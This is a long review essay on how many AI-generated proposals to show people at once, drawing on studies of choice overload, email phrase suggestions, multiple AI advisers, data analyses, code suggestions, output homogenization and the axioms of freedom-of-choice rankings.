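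A designer can avoid this by applying the method to a short list of meanings or strategies and writing the text afterwards. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) tests prediction sets on tutoring and on writing reviews. In tutoring, where the right strategy is often unclear, the sets were often large, and more than half of them included generic answers. Large sets may accurately reflect how many replies would work, but they don't help a tutor who wants a short list. Allowing more errors would shrink the sets but make them less reliable. The sets for reviewing were narrower, with cost savings of up to about 50%, though quality fell slightly on one collection of reviews.

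More information can make the sets smaller. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) applies conformal prediction to ten types of decision that AI agents face in scientific research. A model that used the current state of the research produced sets 57% smaller than one that used only the question, at similar coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives a mathematical basis for using such a reduction to measure the value of the extra information. This suggests that a system that serves people should look for more context, or ask a short question, before showing a long list.

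This could work for everyday text with intents like Smart Reply's. A designer could calibrate on past emails, treating the intent of the reply each person sent as the right answer. If a message got probabilities of 80% for accepting and 20% for declining, both intents would pass a 15% cutoff, and the system would write one reply for each. If another message got 95% for "you're welcome", the system would show only that reply.

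The duplicate-customer function is harder. Developers can accept only versions that the tool offered, so if the designer counts the accepted version as the right answer, the sets could reach 90% coverage and still never include the version that some developers wanted.

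## What experiments on the number of proposals found

Researchers have varied how many jams, films, email phrases, predictions, data analyses or drone designs they gave people. The results look inconsistent, partly because the researchers measured different things. For example, a longer list can slow a person down but also save them from a mistake.

### Choice overload

Much of the worry about long lists goes back to an experiment in a grocery store. Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When choice is demotivating*, set up a tasting table with either 24 or six exotic jams and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. About 60% of passing customers stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But 30% of the people who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Of all the customers who walked past, about 12% bought jam when the table held six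 and about 2% when it held 24.

Psychologists use the term "choice overload" when extra options make people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they chose. In their experiments, Iyengar and Lepper found that people with many options enjoyed making the choice more than people with few, but also found it harder and more frustrating.

The jam study compared six options with 24, so it doesn't support showing one proposal instead of three. The situations also differ, because shoppers lose very little by leaving without jam, while a developer who needs a function still has to get one.

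Other researchers have found overload with pens, coffee and chocolates, but many attempts to reproduce it failed. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. Research Live's *New frontiers* describes the average effect as effectively zero. More options increased purchases in some settings and reduced them in others. According to *Too many choices* (2010), a University of Chicago summary, the three researchers couldn't identify any conditions in which a larger assortment would reliably put people off. More options did help people who already had clear preferences.

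Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 53 experiments and did find such conditions. Overload is more likely when:

- the options are complex, for example because none is clearly the best;
- the task is difficult, for example because time is short;
- people are unsure what they want;
- people want to choose with as little effort as possible.

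Once Chernev and colleagues took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. The plain average can still be zero, because experiments in which people knew what they wanted can cancel out those in which they didn't. But Zhang and Xu, who used mathematical analysis and simulations to try to reconcile the findings, note that researchers still widely see them as inconsistent.

By this list, a developer with a deadline, ten long functions to read and no firm view about near-matches is likely to be overloaded, while someone who opens a gallery of pictures for fun is unlikely to be. The third condition is a problem for supporters of large sets, who recommend them especially for people who don't yet know what they want. Those people have the most to learn from a large set but are also the most likely to find it too much.

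The experiments have another limit as evidence about AI proposals. Chernev and colleagues compared four measures: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the decision, and switching to another option. These measure how people feel about choosing or whether they make and keep a choice, not how good the choice is. A person can be less satisfied with a choice from a long list and still have picked something better.

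An experiment with film recommendations shows how the good and bad effects of a long list can cancel out. In *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* (2010), Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues gave people personal recommendations and asked them to pick a film. Some saw five films and others saw 20, and the researchers also varied how good the films in the longer list were. People found 20 good films more attractive as a set than five, but harder to choose from, and they spent more time looking. They were about equally satisfied with the film they picked, so the shorter list looks like the better default for someone who just wants a film for tonight. But the experiment didn't test showing only one film, and satisfaction just after choosing isn't the same as enjoying the film.

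### Phrases for an email

The most detailed experiment on how many text suggestions to show is *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021). In it, 156 people wrote four short emails each, such as a birthday greeting to a manager. Each person wrote one email with no suggestions and the others with one, three or six. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from GPT-2, an early language model far weaker than current ones. They appeared in a list a quarter of a second after the writer stopped typing.

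| Phrases shown | Lists from which people took a phrase | Time to choose a phrase | Accepted phrases that people edited | Words from suggestions per email | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 196 s |
| One | 10% | 2.4 s | 26% | 14.7 | 188 s |
| Three | 15% | 4.0 s | 20% | 21.5 | 209 s |
| Six | 19% | 5.5 s | 18% | 19.7 | 247 s |

With a longer list, people were more likely to find a phrase they could use and less likely to edit it afterwards. But each phrase after the first added about 0.6 seconds to the time it took to choose, and people spent almost a minute longer on the email with six phrases than with one. That difference was statistically significant, while the 21-second difference between one phrase and three could be due to chance. Emails averaged 44 to 48 words in every condition, so the extra time didn't go into writing longer ones.

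Showing six phrases instead of one didn't save much typing either. Emails written with six phrases contained about five more suggested words, which would take less than eight seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Any benefit from the extra minute must have been better wording or help with what to say. More than a fifth of participants mentioned inspiration as something they liked, and 9% said the suggestions had helped when they were stuck. However, nobody rated the finished emails, so the experiment can't show whether they were better.

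The benefit of six phrases over three also depended on who was writing. Buschek and colleagues estimated that, for native English speakers, showing three phrases instead of one raised the odds of accepting something by 49%. Showing six raised the odds by the same amount, so the last three phrases apparently added nothing. Non-native speakers gained more from six phrases than from three. A single phrase also seemed to speed them up, from 234 seconds per email to 215, while it slowed native speakers from 140 to 148, though these differences are small and may be chance. Fluent writers can usually type a phrase sooner than they can judge someone else's, but people writing in a second language may recognise a good phrase that they couldn't have produced.

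People also picked phrases near the top of the list more often. In lists of three, they picked the first phrase 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%. In lists of six, they picked the first phrase 5.8% of the time and the last two 1.6%. A good ranking should produce some of this difference, since the system put its likeliest phrase first. People may also have stopped reading partway down. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the system never shuffled the order.

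These figures also show that some people who would have settled for the first phrase chose a later one when shown three. People accepted a phrase that appeared alone about 10% of the time, but picked the top phrase in a list of three only 7.3% of the time. They also made fewer edits, so the later phrase was probably closer to what they wanted. Counting only acceptances would miss this improvement.

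The suggestions also changed people's wording. In the birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions, while phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when they wrote with them. In an email to a job candidate the writer had supposedly just phoned, references to the call were 10 to 12 times as common without suggestions. The model offered stock phrases that could go in almost any email, and these sometimes seem to have replaced the details that made the email specific.

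Buschek and colleagues picked these examples from emails written with and without suggestions, so the examples don't show whether six phrases steer people more than one does. In the questionnaires, the number of phrases had no significant effect on how much people felt the suggestions had influenced them or on whether they felt like the author. People who accepted more suggestions felt less like the author, although most still agreed that they were the author.

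When asked about the number of phrases, 62% of people called three "just right", compared with 44% for six and 34% for one. Many phone keyboards also show three, so familiarity may explain part of this preference.

### Advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people make better predictions with one, three or five AI advisers. The 260 participants in this part of the study each did one of three tasks. They predicted whether a person in 1990s America earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. For each of 50 short profiles, they made a prediction, read each adviser's prediction and reasons one at a time, and then gave a final answer.

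The advisers were small statistical models, and each was right in exactly 70% of cases. A language model turned their reasoning into sentences. People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the median score was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Both differences were statistically significant. People with five advisers didn't do significantly better than people with one on either task. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference.

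This is weak evidence that five advisers are worse than three. Each group had only about 30 people, and an experiment of that size misses a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. On the dating task, people with five advisers scored higher than people with one, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Those with five also had to read 250 pieces of advice and answer a question about each, so they may simply have become tired.

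Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to close votes. When four of the five advisers agreed, people's answers improved after they read the advice. When the vote was three to two, their answers didn't improve on any task, and people often became less confident. But a close vote probably means the case is hard and the majority is less reliable, so even someone who used the advice perfectly might gain little.

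Each prediction in this experiment had only two possible answers, so five advisers could offer at most two different proposals, and at least three of them had to agree. The extra advisers could still help by showing how much support each answer had. If advisers were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The real advisers had all learned from the same 500 past cases, so they probably shared many mistakes and gained less from a majority vote.

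People were still persuaded when the advisers agreed with each other. On the income task, people switched 84% of the time when all three advisers contradicted their first answer, and 44% of the time when only two did. Switching helped when the advisers were right. But when a person's first answer was right and two or all three advisers were wrong, the person kept it 60% of the time if one adviser agreed with them and 21% of the time if none did. Some programmers who used Copilot's pane of ten suggestions also took repetition as a sign that the code was right. A system that shows three near-copies of a mistake may therefore mislead people more than one that shows the mistake once.

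On the income task, people with three advisers also felt less that the decision was their own, rating their autonomy at 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.9 for people with one adviser and 4.2 for people with five. This result may not hold up, because the other two tasks showed no such difference and it is hard to explain why three advisers would reduce autonomy when five didn't. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that more advice always makes people feel more in control.

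### One data analysis or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether alternatives keep people from relying too much on a single result. Their 48 participants considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights. For each question, experts had already worked out at least nine defensible ways to analyse the data, some of which gave a positive answer and some a negative one.

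Participants first marked what they thought the answer was. They then looked at what they believed was an AI agent's work and marked their answer again. Everyone saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other, with half seeing three and half seeing nine.

The researchers measured reliance with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (result shown − first answer)

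A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If someone starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6, the weight is 0.6.

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to an extreme result by about 0.28, and their final answers were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses. That extra time wouldn't be worthwhile for choosing a phrase in an email, but it would be for someone about to publish a finding or buy tickets for a whole class.

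The benefit is probably larger here than in ordinary use, because the single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose these extremes to see whether people would follow a misleading but defensible result. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would pick an extreme only 22% of the time. If it picked the middle one, people would gain much less from seeing the rest.

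Going from three analyses to nine changed little. The weight on extreme results fell by a further 0.08, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10. People spent about 26 seconds longer, again with a wide margin of error. They reported slightly less of the mental effort that goes into learning, but this difference was uncertain too. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison as one of their main tests, and only 24 people saw each number of analyses.

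There is good reason to expect a small difference, though, because the three analyses were those with the lowest, middle and highest results. People who saw three already knew how far apart the answers could be, and the other six only added results in between. This result supports showing three analyses chosen to span the range. Three picked at random would often miss one end of it, and three runs of the same agent might all make the same choices.

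### Drone designs and story ideas

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025), 156 university students had to pick the best of several drones designed by an AI system for each of three jobs, such as watching for wildfires. Twenty-nine of the students flew drones as pilots or hobbyists, and the rest were taking an engineering course. The students chose from two designs for one job, eight for another and 16 for the third. They chose from each set three times, first using pictures, then performance figures, and finally both.

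The best design was the one that ranked first when the researchers gave equal weight to hover time, two measures of lift, and price. The table shows how often people picked it.

| Designs shown | Picking at random | Pictures only | Figures only | Pictures and figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 6% | 1% | 41% | 24% |

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that large sets overwhelm people, and they suggest limiting how many designs a tool shows at once. But they point out that set size wasn't their main question. Each number of designs came with a different job, and the choice between two designs was much easier because one drone could hover for twice as long as the other and lift nearly twice as much, and it cost $187 less.

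Among the 16 designs, the winner hovered longest and lifted most but cost $1,584. When choosing from figures, almost a quarter of the students picked another drone, which hovered nearly as long and cost $646. These students may have given price more weight than the researchers' formula did, which isn't obviously a mistake.

Most of the drop in accuracy also came between two designs and eight. When the number doubled from eight to 16, accuracy with figures alone fell only from 48% to 41%, whereas it would have halved if people had been choosing at random.

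In general, counting how often people find the best option makes large sets look worse than they are. Suppose the quality of designs follows a bell curve. The better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a typical design, while the second best of 16 is 1.28 better. Someone who always picks the second best of 16 has an accuracy of zero, but on average they end up with a better design than someone who always picks the better of two. To find out whether a large set helps, researchers need to measure how good the chosen design is.

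How people saw the designs mattered at least as much as how many they saw. With two designs, adding pictures to the numerical data cut accuracy from 97% to 64%, because many people switched to the drone that looked more conventional. They may have been biased, or may have noticed problems the simulator missed.

People using ideas for stories don't have to find a best option. In an experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024, nearly 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories in the one-idea group 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable they were for publication) than the stories of people who worked alone. In the five-idea group, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%.

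This favours offering several ideas, but the writers asked for them one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. Most didn't use all five. The experiment therefore tested the option of getting more ideas rather than showing five at once. Writers who were satisfied early didn't have to read or ignore the remaining ideas, as they would with a list of five.

### Different outcomes favour different numbers

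The results conflict less once they are sorted by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Main evidence | Set size it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Emails took longer with six phrases than with one (Buschek and colleagues); several analyses took longer than one (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | One, or none for fast typists |
| Accuracy | Three advisers beat one on two of three tasks; five were not significantly better than one (Tsuchiya and Baba) | A few |
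| Satisfaction | The average effect in shopping experiments was near zero; people were about as happy with a film from 20 as from five | No general answer |
| Reliance on a misleading result | Several analyses reduced it, and nine did little more than three (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | A few that span the range |
| Creativity | Access to five story ideas helped more than access to one | Several, on request |

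The drone experiment isn't in the table because the difficulty of the choice changed along with the number of designs. The other experiments provide no strong evidence for showing dozens of proposals at once, but hardly any of them tested that many. Apart from the jams and the films, the largest set was nine analyses. None of the experiments compared a small set with a large one organised into groups or a map.

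Even for a single task, the best number of proposals depends on how much a good one is worth to the person. In the email experiment, going from one phrase to three added about 1.6 seconds of reading and raised the chance of finding a usable phrase by 5 percentage points. If people read the whole list every time, the two extra phrases are worth showing only if a usable phrase is worth at least roughly 32 seconds of the person's time (1.6 / 0.05). Going from three phrases to six added about 1.5 seconds and 4 points, which raises that minimum to about 37 seconds.

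Typing four words takes about six seconds, so neither step makes sense as a way to save typing. But someone who has stared at the screen for a minute, unsure how to ask a former colleague for a reference, might gladly spend the extra time. The same person may want three phrases for that sentence and none for the next one. The actual delays are shorter than this calculation suggests, since people often keep typing without looking at the list, but one number still can't suit both moments.

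Each experiment also tried only a few sizes. If three advisers do better than one or five, the best number might still be two or four. Three keeps appearing partly because researchers keep choosing to test it, so its recurrence doesn't show a general rule about human attention.

### Number and variety changed together

Another problem with most of these experiments is that the variety of the proposals changed along with their number. A table with 24 jams, for example, has more flavours than a table with six. Buschek and colleagues showed the most likely phrases without trying to make them differ, and a few of their participants asked for phrases that varied in meaning and not just in wording. Native speakers may have gained nothing from the fourth phrase because it said the same thing as the first. Six phrases with different meanings might have done better, or might have taken even longer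 to read.

The experiments with advisers and with data analyses come closest to separating the effect of the number of proposals from the effect of their variety. Five advisers could give no more distinct answers than three, and nine analyses covered the same range of results as three. In both experiments, the larger set brought little or no measurable gain. This fits the view that people benefit mainly from new possibilities rather than from the number of proposals. But two experiments with small groups can't establish that, and neither included a larger set that was also more varied.

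A cleaner experiment would change the two things separately. For the function that removes duplicate customers, it could have four groups of developers:

| | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Three functions | Three exact-match versions | One each of exact match, same email and near-match |
| Nine functions | Nine exact-match versions | Three each of exact match, same email and near-match |

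Comparing the columns would show the effect of variety when the number of functions stays the same, and comparing the rows would show the effect of six more functions when the kinds of behaviour stay the same. To measure these effects properly, the researchers would first have to find out how each developer wanted the list handled, then check whether the chosen function did that and how long the choice took.

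Such an experiment would be harder to run with nine different kinds of behaviour. The first three ways of defining a duplicate customer are all sensible, but the ninth might match people by postcode and first initial, which almost nobody wants. If developers did badly with that set, the cause might be the number of functions or their lower quality. Researchers would need to check the quality of every function separately to tell which.

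## Whether people see the variety and use it

A developer who sees an exact-match, a same-email and a near-match function benefits from the variety only if the functions treat the customer list differently, the developer notices the difference, and it changes which function they pick.

Making variety easier to see can change more choices than producing more of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set contains a real alternative 60% of the time, people notice it in half of those cases, and half of those who notice it prefer it. The variety then changes 15% of choices. If every set contained a real alternative, the figure would rise to 25%. If people instead noticed every alternative already there, it would rise to 30%.

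### How alike the proposals are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked language models 100 open-ended questions based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings. Answers with the same meaning score close to 1, and answers to unrelated questions score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8.

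Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these scores make the answers look more repetitive than they are. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and tone, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Pairs of metaphors that compared time to different things, such as a river and a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do seem to repeat ideas, but a high score doesn't prove that two answers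 share one. Answers from the least similar pairs of models scored about the same as answers with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and about 80% of the answers mentioned a river. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, 85% did. If someone saw three of those single-metaphor answers at random, all three would mention a river 62% of the time. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

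People might not do much better, since comparing time to a river goes back to ancient Greece. Neither team had human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that most came from AI.

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 1,477 human-written practice problems from a published maths curriculum with problems that six language models wrote for the same units. They sorted the problems by what the student has to do, such as compute an answer, interpret a graph or find the mistake in someone's reasoning. They also tried two prompts meant to increase variety, each asking for 20 problems at once.

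| Source of the problems | Share that ask for a computation | Chance that three random problems all do |
|---|---|---|
| Published curriculum | 49% | 12% |
| Models, plain request | 81% | 53% |
| Models, prompts for variety | 64% | 26% |

The last column assumes that the three problems are independent. On that assumption, a teacher who asked for three problems in order to choose between activities would often have no choice. Comparing the plain request with curricula is slightly unfair, because a model wrote each problem without seeing the others, while curriculum writers presumably plan theirs as a set. But the prompts for variety let the model plan too, and it still relied heavily on computation problems and very rarely asked students to analyse someone's reasoning.

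### Differences that matter to the person

Some of the variety that Tan and colleagues got from their prompts was superficial. "Solve 3*x* + 5 = 20" and "Solve 4*y* + 7 = 31" share few symbols, but a student solves both the same way. When the researchers replaced names and numbers with placeholders, a quarter to a half of the reduction in word overlap disappeared for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

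Embeddings can also overstate variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one embedding measure of variety. They also had a language model label the idea behind each answer. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. But the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify.

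*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the differences people care about depend on the task. Stories can differ usefully in plot, genre or tone, while solutions to a maths problem can use different strategies but should reach the same answer. If someone asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, two different answers can't both be right.

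In one study, 22 people judged whether the answers in 105 pairs differed in a way that mattered. Half used a general definition of a meaningful difference, and the other half used a definition written for each type of task. The two groups largely agreed. Language models given the task-specific definitions also matched people's judgements closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was about 0.8 for an embedding measure and about 0.65 for a measure based on vocabulary.

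The study was small, and people agreed with each other least about creative writing. It also measured only whether answers differed, not whether anyone would want them. A person can see that two holiday plans are completely different and want neither.

Sometimes a set of proposals should vary in some respects but not in others. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The person should see a range of treatments, but the facts about dangerous doses and drug interactions should be the same in every answer. A system that just asks a model for "diverse" answers might vary the facts too. Jain and colleagues found that prompts asking for variety without saying what kind led models to give about two different answers to factual questions that had only one.

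### Telling proposals apart

People often notice variety in things they enjoy. Robinson and Brown had 92 people rate personalised music lists, some of which the researchers had made more varied. The participants recognised all of the varied lists as more diverse and were more satisfied with them overall.

Whether people notice variety may also depend on the order of the list. *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022) points out that *intra-list similarity*, a standard measure of how alike the items in a list are, ignores order. A list of five comedies followed by five thrillers gets the same score as one that alternates between them. But someone who stops after five films will see only comedies in the first list and a mixture in the second.

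Differences between pieces of code are harder to see. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 17 programmers received five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. Eight had an editor that ran any suggestion they previewed and showed the values it produced beside each line. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements to see those values. The suggestions came from models much weaker than current ones.

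Four of the nine programmers without live values said the suggestions were hard to distinguish, and one described them as "almost the same thing". Two of the eight with live values said the values helped them choose between suggestions. These were comments in interviews, so they don't show how many people in each group could tell the suggestions apart.

In one task, programmers had to write code to find the most common pair of letters in a string and, if there was a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was correct. Three programmers without live values submitted code that didn't follow the rule for ties. One of them had never run the code. The other two had run only one suggestion, so they didn't see that others gave different results for the same string. One of these two had relied on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

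Nobody with live values made this mistake, although the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Five of those eight noticed the tie by looking at the code's intermediate values.

Running every suggestion by hand was difficult too. In the other task, on a table of data about dogs, a programmer without live values added a print statement to each suggestion and ran all five, but by the end had forgotten which ones looked decent.

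### Making the differences visible

The editor in that study showed the values for one suggestion at a time. A system could instead run all of its proposals on the same input and show the results together. This is useful only if the proposals produce different results on that input.

In the duplicate-customer example, suppose the near-match function compares only names and street addresses. The table shows how many customers each of the three functions would find in each pair of records.

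| Pair of records | Exact match | Same email | Near-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical records | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "J. Smith" and "John Smith", same address, different emails | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ann Lee and Raj Patel, different addresses, shared office email | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Father and son with the same name and address, different emails | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The identical records don't help the developer choose a function, because all three treat them alike. The next two pairs together distinguish all three functions. The father and son don't separate them any further, but they show a problem with near-matching that "J. Smith" doesn't. Reading the table takes a few seconds, while reading the three functions might take 12 minutes.

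To find pairs like these, the system can generate many test records, run every function on them and keep the records on which the functions disagree. The same tests reveal redundant functions, though they can miss a rare case where two functions differ. The method works only if the system can run the proposals safely on small examples, which is partly why Ferdowsi and colleagues limited their study to self-contained tasks.

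Highlighting differences in the text is simpler and works for more kinds of proposal. It suits two versions of an email or a contract, where the exact wording matters. With code, it can draw attention to unimportant differences. Renaming a variable may produce twenty highlights, while a change that makes the code delete the wrong customer records produces one. A system can reduce this problem by giving the functions the same variable names and layout before comparing them.

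Labels such as "merges records with the same email" are even quicker to read. But a label can be wrong, as the comment about ties was in the programming study, so it is safer to base labels on what each function did in tests than on the model's description of its code. The system can't test a story or a holiday plan this way, but a second model could check each label against the text, though it might make the same mistake as the first.

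Any of these aids can also hide something. A table of test results doesn't show that one function is much harder to maintain, and a short label leaves out most of what a function does. These aids work best for deciding which proposal to read first.

### When there is no clear reason to choose

Even when people can tell options apart, they may not know which one to prefer. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995, *JAMA*) mailed family physicians the same description of a patient with osteoarthritis. Some physicians had to decide whether to prescribe a particular drug, and 72% prescribed it. Others could choose between two drugs, and only 53% of them prescribed either.

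This is odd, because a physician who would have prescribed the first drug could still have done so. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and so started neither. They found similar effects when neurologists and neurosurgeons made decisions about artery surgery, and when members of the Ontario parliament considered closing hospitals.

A redundant AI proposal takes time to read and may also keep a person from accepting any proposal. For example, a developer who can't tell which of two similar functions is better might reject both and write the code by hand.

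The evidence for this is indirect. The physicians were responding to written cases, and not prescribing a drug is a reasonable choice for many patients. Seeing a second drug may also have led some of them to think that no treatment was clearly good. The study didn't compare a similar second option with a very different one, so it can't show that similarity caused the drop. It does show that adding even a second option can make people less likely to choose either.

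### Whether variety changes the choice

Variety could make choosing easier or harder. If five films are nearly the same, there is little reason to prefer one, but picking the wrong one does little harm. If they are very different, it is easier to find a reason to choose one, but the person gives up more, such as the thriller they miss by choosing the comedy. The psychologists Scholten and Sherman therefore suggested that people might choose most easily from moderately varied sets.

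Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) tested this with films in *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*. To change the variety of a list without changing how good the films were, they used a recommendation system that learns hidden features of films from people's ratings. These features can correspond to qualities such as how serious or escapist a film is.

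Suppose there are two such features and a person cares about both equally. A film that scores 8 and 2 has the same average as one that scores 2 and 8 or one that scores 5 and 5. The system predicts the person will like all three equally, although the first two are very different. A designer can therefore choose films that are close together or far apart on these features while keeping their predicted appeal about the same.

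Willemsen and colleagues started with a large group of films that the system expected each person to like and made three lists from it:

- The low-variety list contained the films closest to the centre of the group.
- The high-variety list started with the most central film, then repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen.
- The medium-variety list used the same method but left out the films farthest from the centre.

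Each person rated all three lists in random order, and different people got lists of different lengths. People saw the more varied lists as more diverse and more attractive, which made the trade-offs and the choice feel easier. The results suggest that, for films like these, having clear reasons to choose matters more than having to give something up.

*Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg, 2016) continued this work. In its experiments on varied lists, the screen showed only film titles until the person moved the mouse over one, which brought up its poster and details, so the researchers could measure how many films people looked at and how much effort they made. According to a summary in *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), people put more effort into a list of 20 films than into a list of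 five, and this made the choice harder and reduced their satisfaction.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a few different proposals are better than many similar ones. Choosing was easier when the list was varied and harder when it was long, which favours a short, varied list. But in the film experiment by Bollen and colleagues, people were about as satisfied with a film chosen from a long list as with one chosen from a short list, so the extra effort may not always make people less satisfied.

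The method also tested variety under favorable conditions, because the system could choose from many films with nearly the same predicted rating. But a model with one good solution to a programming problem and two mediocre ones can add variety only by showing the developer worse code.

Finally, someone might find it easier to choose from a varied list and enjoy looking through it, but still pick the film they would have picked anyway. To find out whether variety changes choices, researchers have to look at what people pick.

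### Picking the poster in the middle

Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, arranged posters on a scale from −3, the most minimal, to +3, the busiest, and showed 50 people 16 sets of eight posters. High-variety sets covered the whole scale, and low-variety sets stayed between −1 and +1. Each set included two "centre" posters, which the researchers tracked. In separate tasks, people picked the poster they liked most and the one that best represented the set.

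| Task | Centre posters picked, high variety | Centre posters picked, low variety |
|---|---|---|
| Poster they liked most | 56% | 34% |
| Poster that best represented the set | 66% | 38% |

Picking at random would give 25% in every case. People noticed the variety. They rated the high-variety sets 5.7 out of 7 for how different the posters were, and the others 3.2. Yet they were more likely to choose a centre poster when the set was more varied. Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average poster when they see several at once, and that this draws them towards the middle. If so, making a set more varied might not lead people to choose more varied designs.

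However, the apparent effect of variety could come entirely from how the researchers counted people's choices. The low-variety sets contained four posters at the centre of the scale, but the researchers counted only two of them. If people picked the other two just as often, they chose a central poster 68% of the time, more often than in the high-variety sets.

The result for the high-variety sets doesn't have this problem. Each centre poster got an average of 28% of the choices, compared with about 7% for each of the other six. There are several possible reasons why people in this study preferred the middle. Chen and Jiao note that people often avoid extreme options, whether or not they form an impression of the average. People may also like posters that are neither very plain nor very busy. The researchers made the sets by hand to control how much the posters varied. Real AI images differ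 in less orderly ways and vary in quality, so they might give different results.

The variety may still have been useful even if people preferred the middle. Someone may need to see a very plain poster and a very busy one to realise that they want something in between. In the high-variety sets, 44% of choices went to posters away from the centre. Some of those posters were two or three steps away, and the low-variety sets didn't include any that far out. The final choices may therefore have been more varied, even though more people chose a centre poster.

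Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same moderately busy poster in two sets, one where all the others are plainer and one where some are plainer and some are busier. If people choose it about as often in both sets, they probably just like that poster. If they choose it much more often when it is in the middle, their choice depends on the other posters as well as on their own taste.

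## Measuring how much choice a set of proposals gives

The poster a person picks doesn't show how much choice they had, because that depends on which other posters they could have picked. Economists and philosophers have tried to measure choice by looking at all the options open to a person, which they call an opportunity set. They ask when one set gives more freedom of choice than another. Their examples are careers, insurance policies and ways of getting to work, but the same reasoning applies to proposals from an AI system.

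### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms, or basic assumptions:

- Any two sets with only one option give equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom, and sets that were equal stay equal. Economists call this axiom independence.

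Each of these sounds reasonable, but together they allow only one way to rank sets, which is to count the options. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give a full proof. The main steps are easy to follow with ways of travelling:

1. A set with only a train and a set with only a blue car give equal freedom, since neither gives a choice.
2. Add a red car to both. By independence, train and red car give the same freedom as blue car and red car. Swapping one option at a time in this way makes any two sets of the same size equal.
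3. Train and red car give more freedom than the train alone. By independence, the larger set stays ahead when both sets gain the same further options, so a set with more options always gives more freedom.

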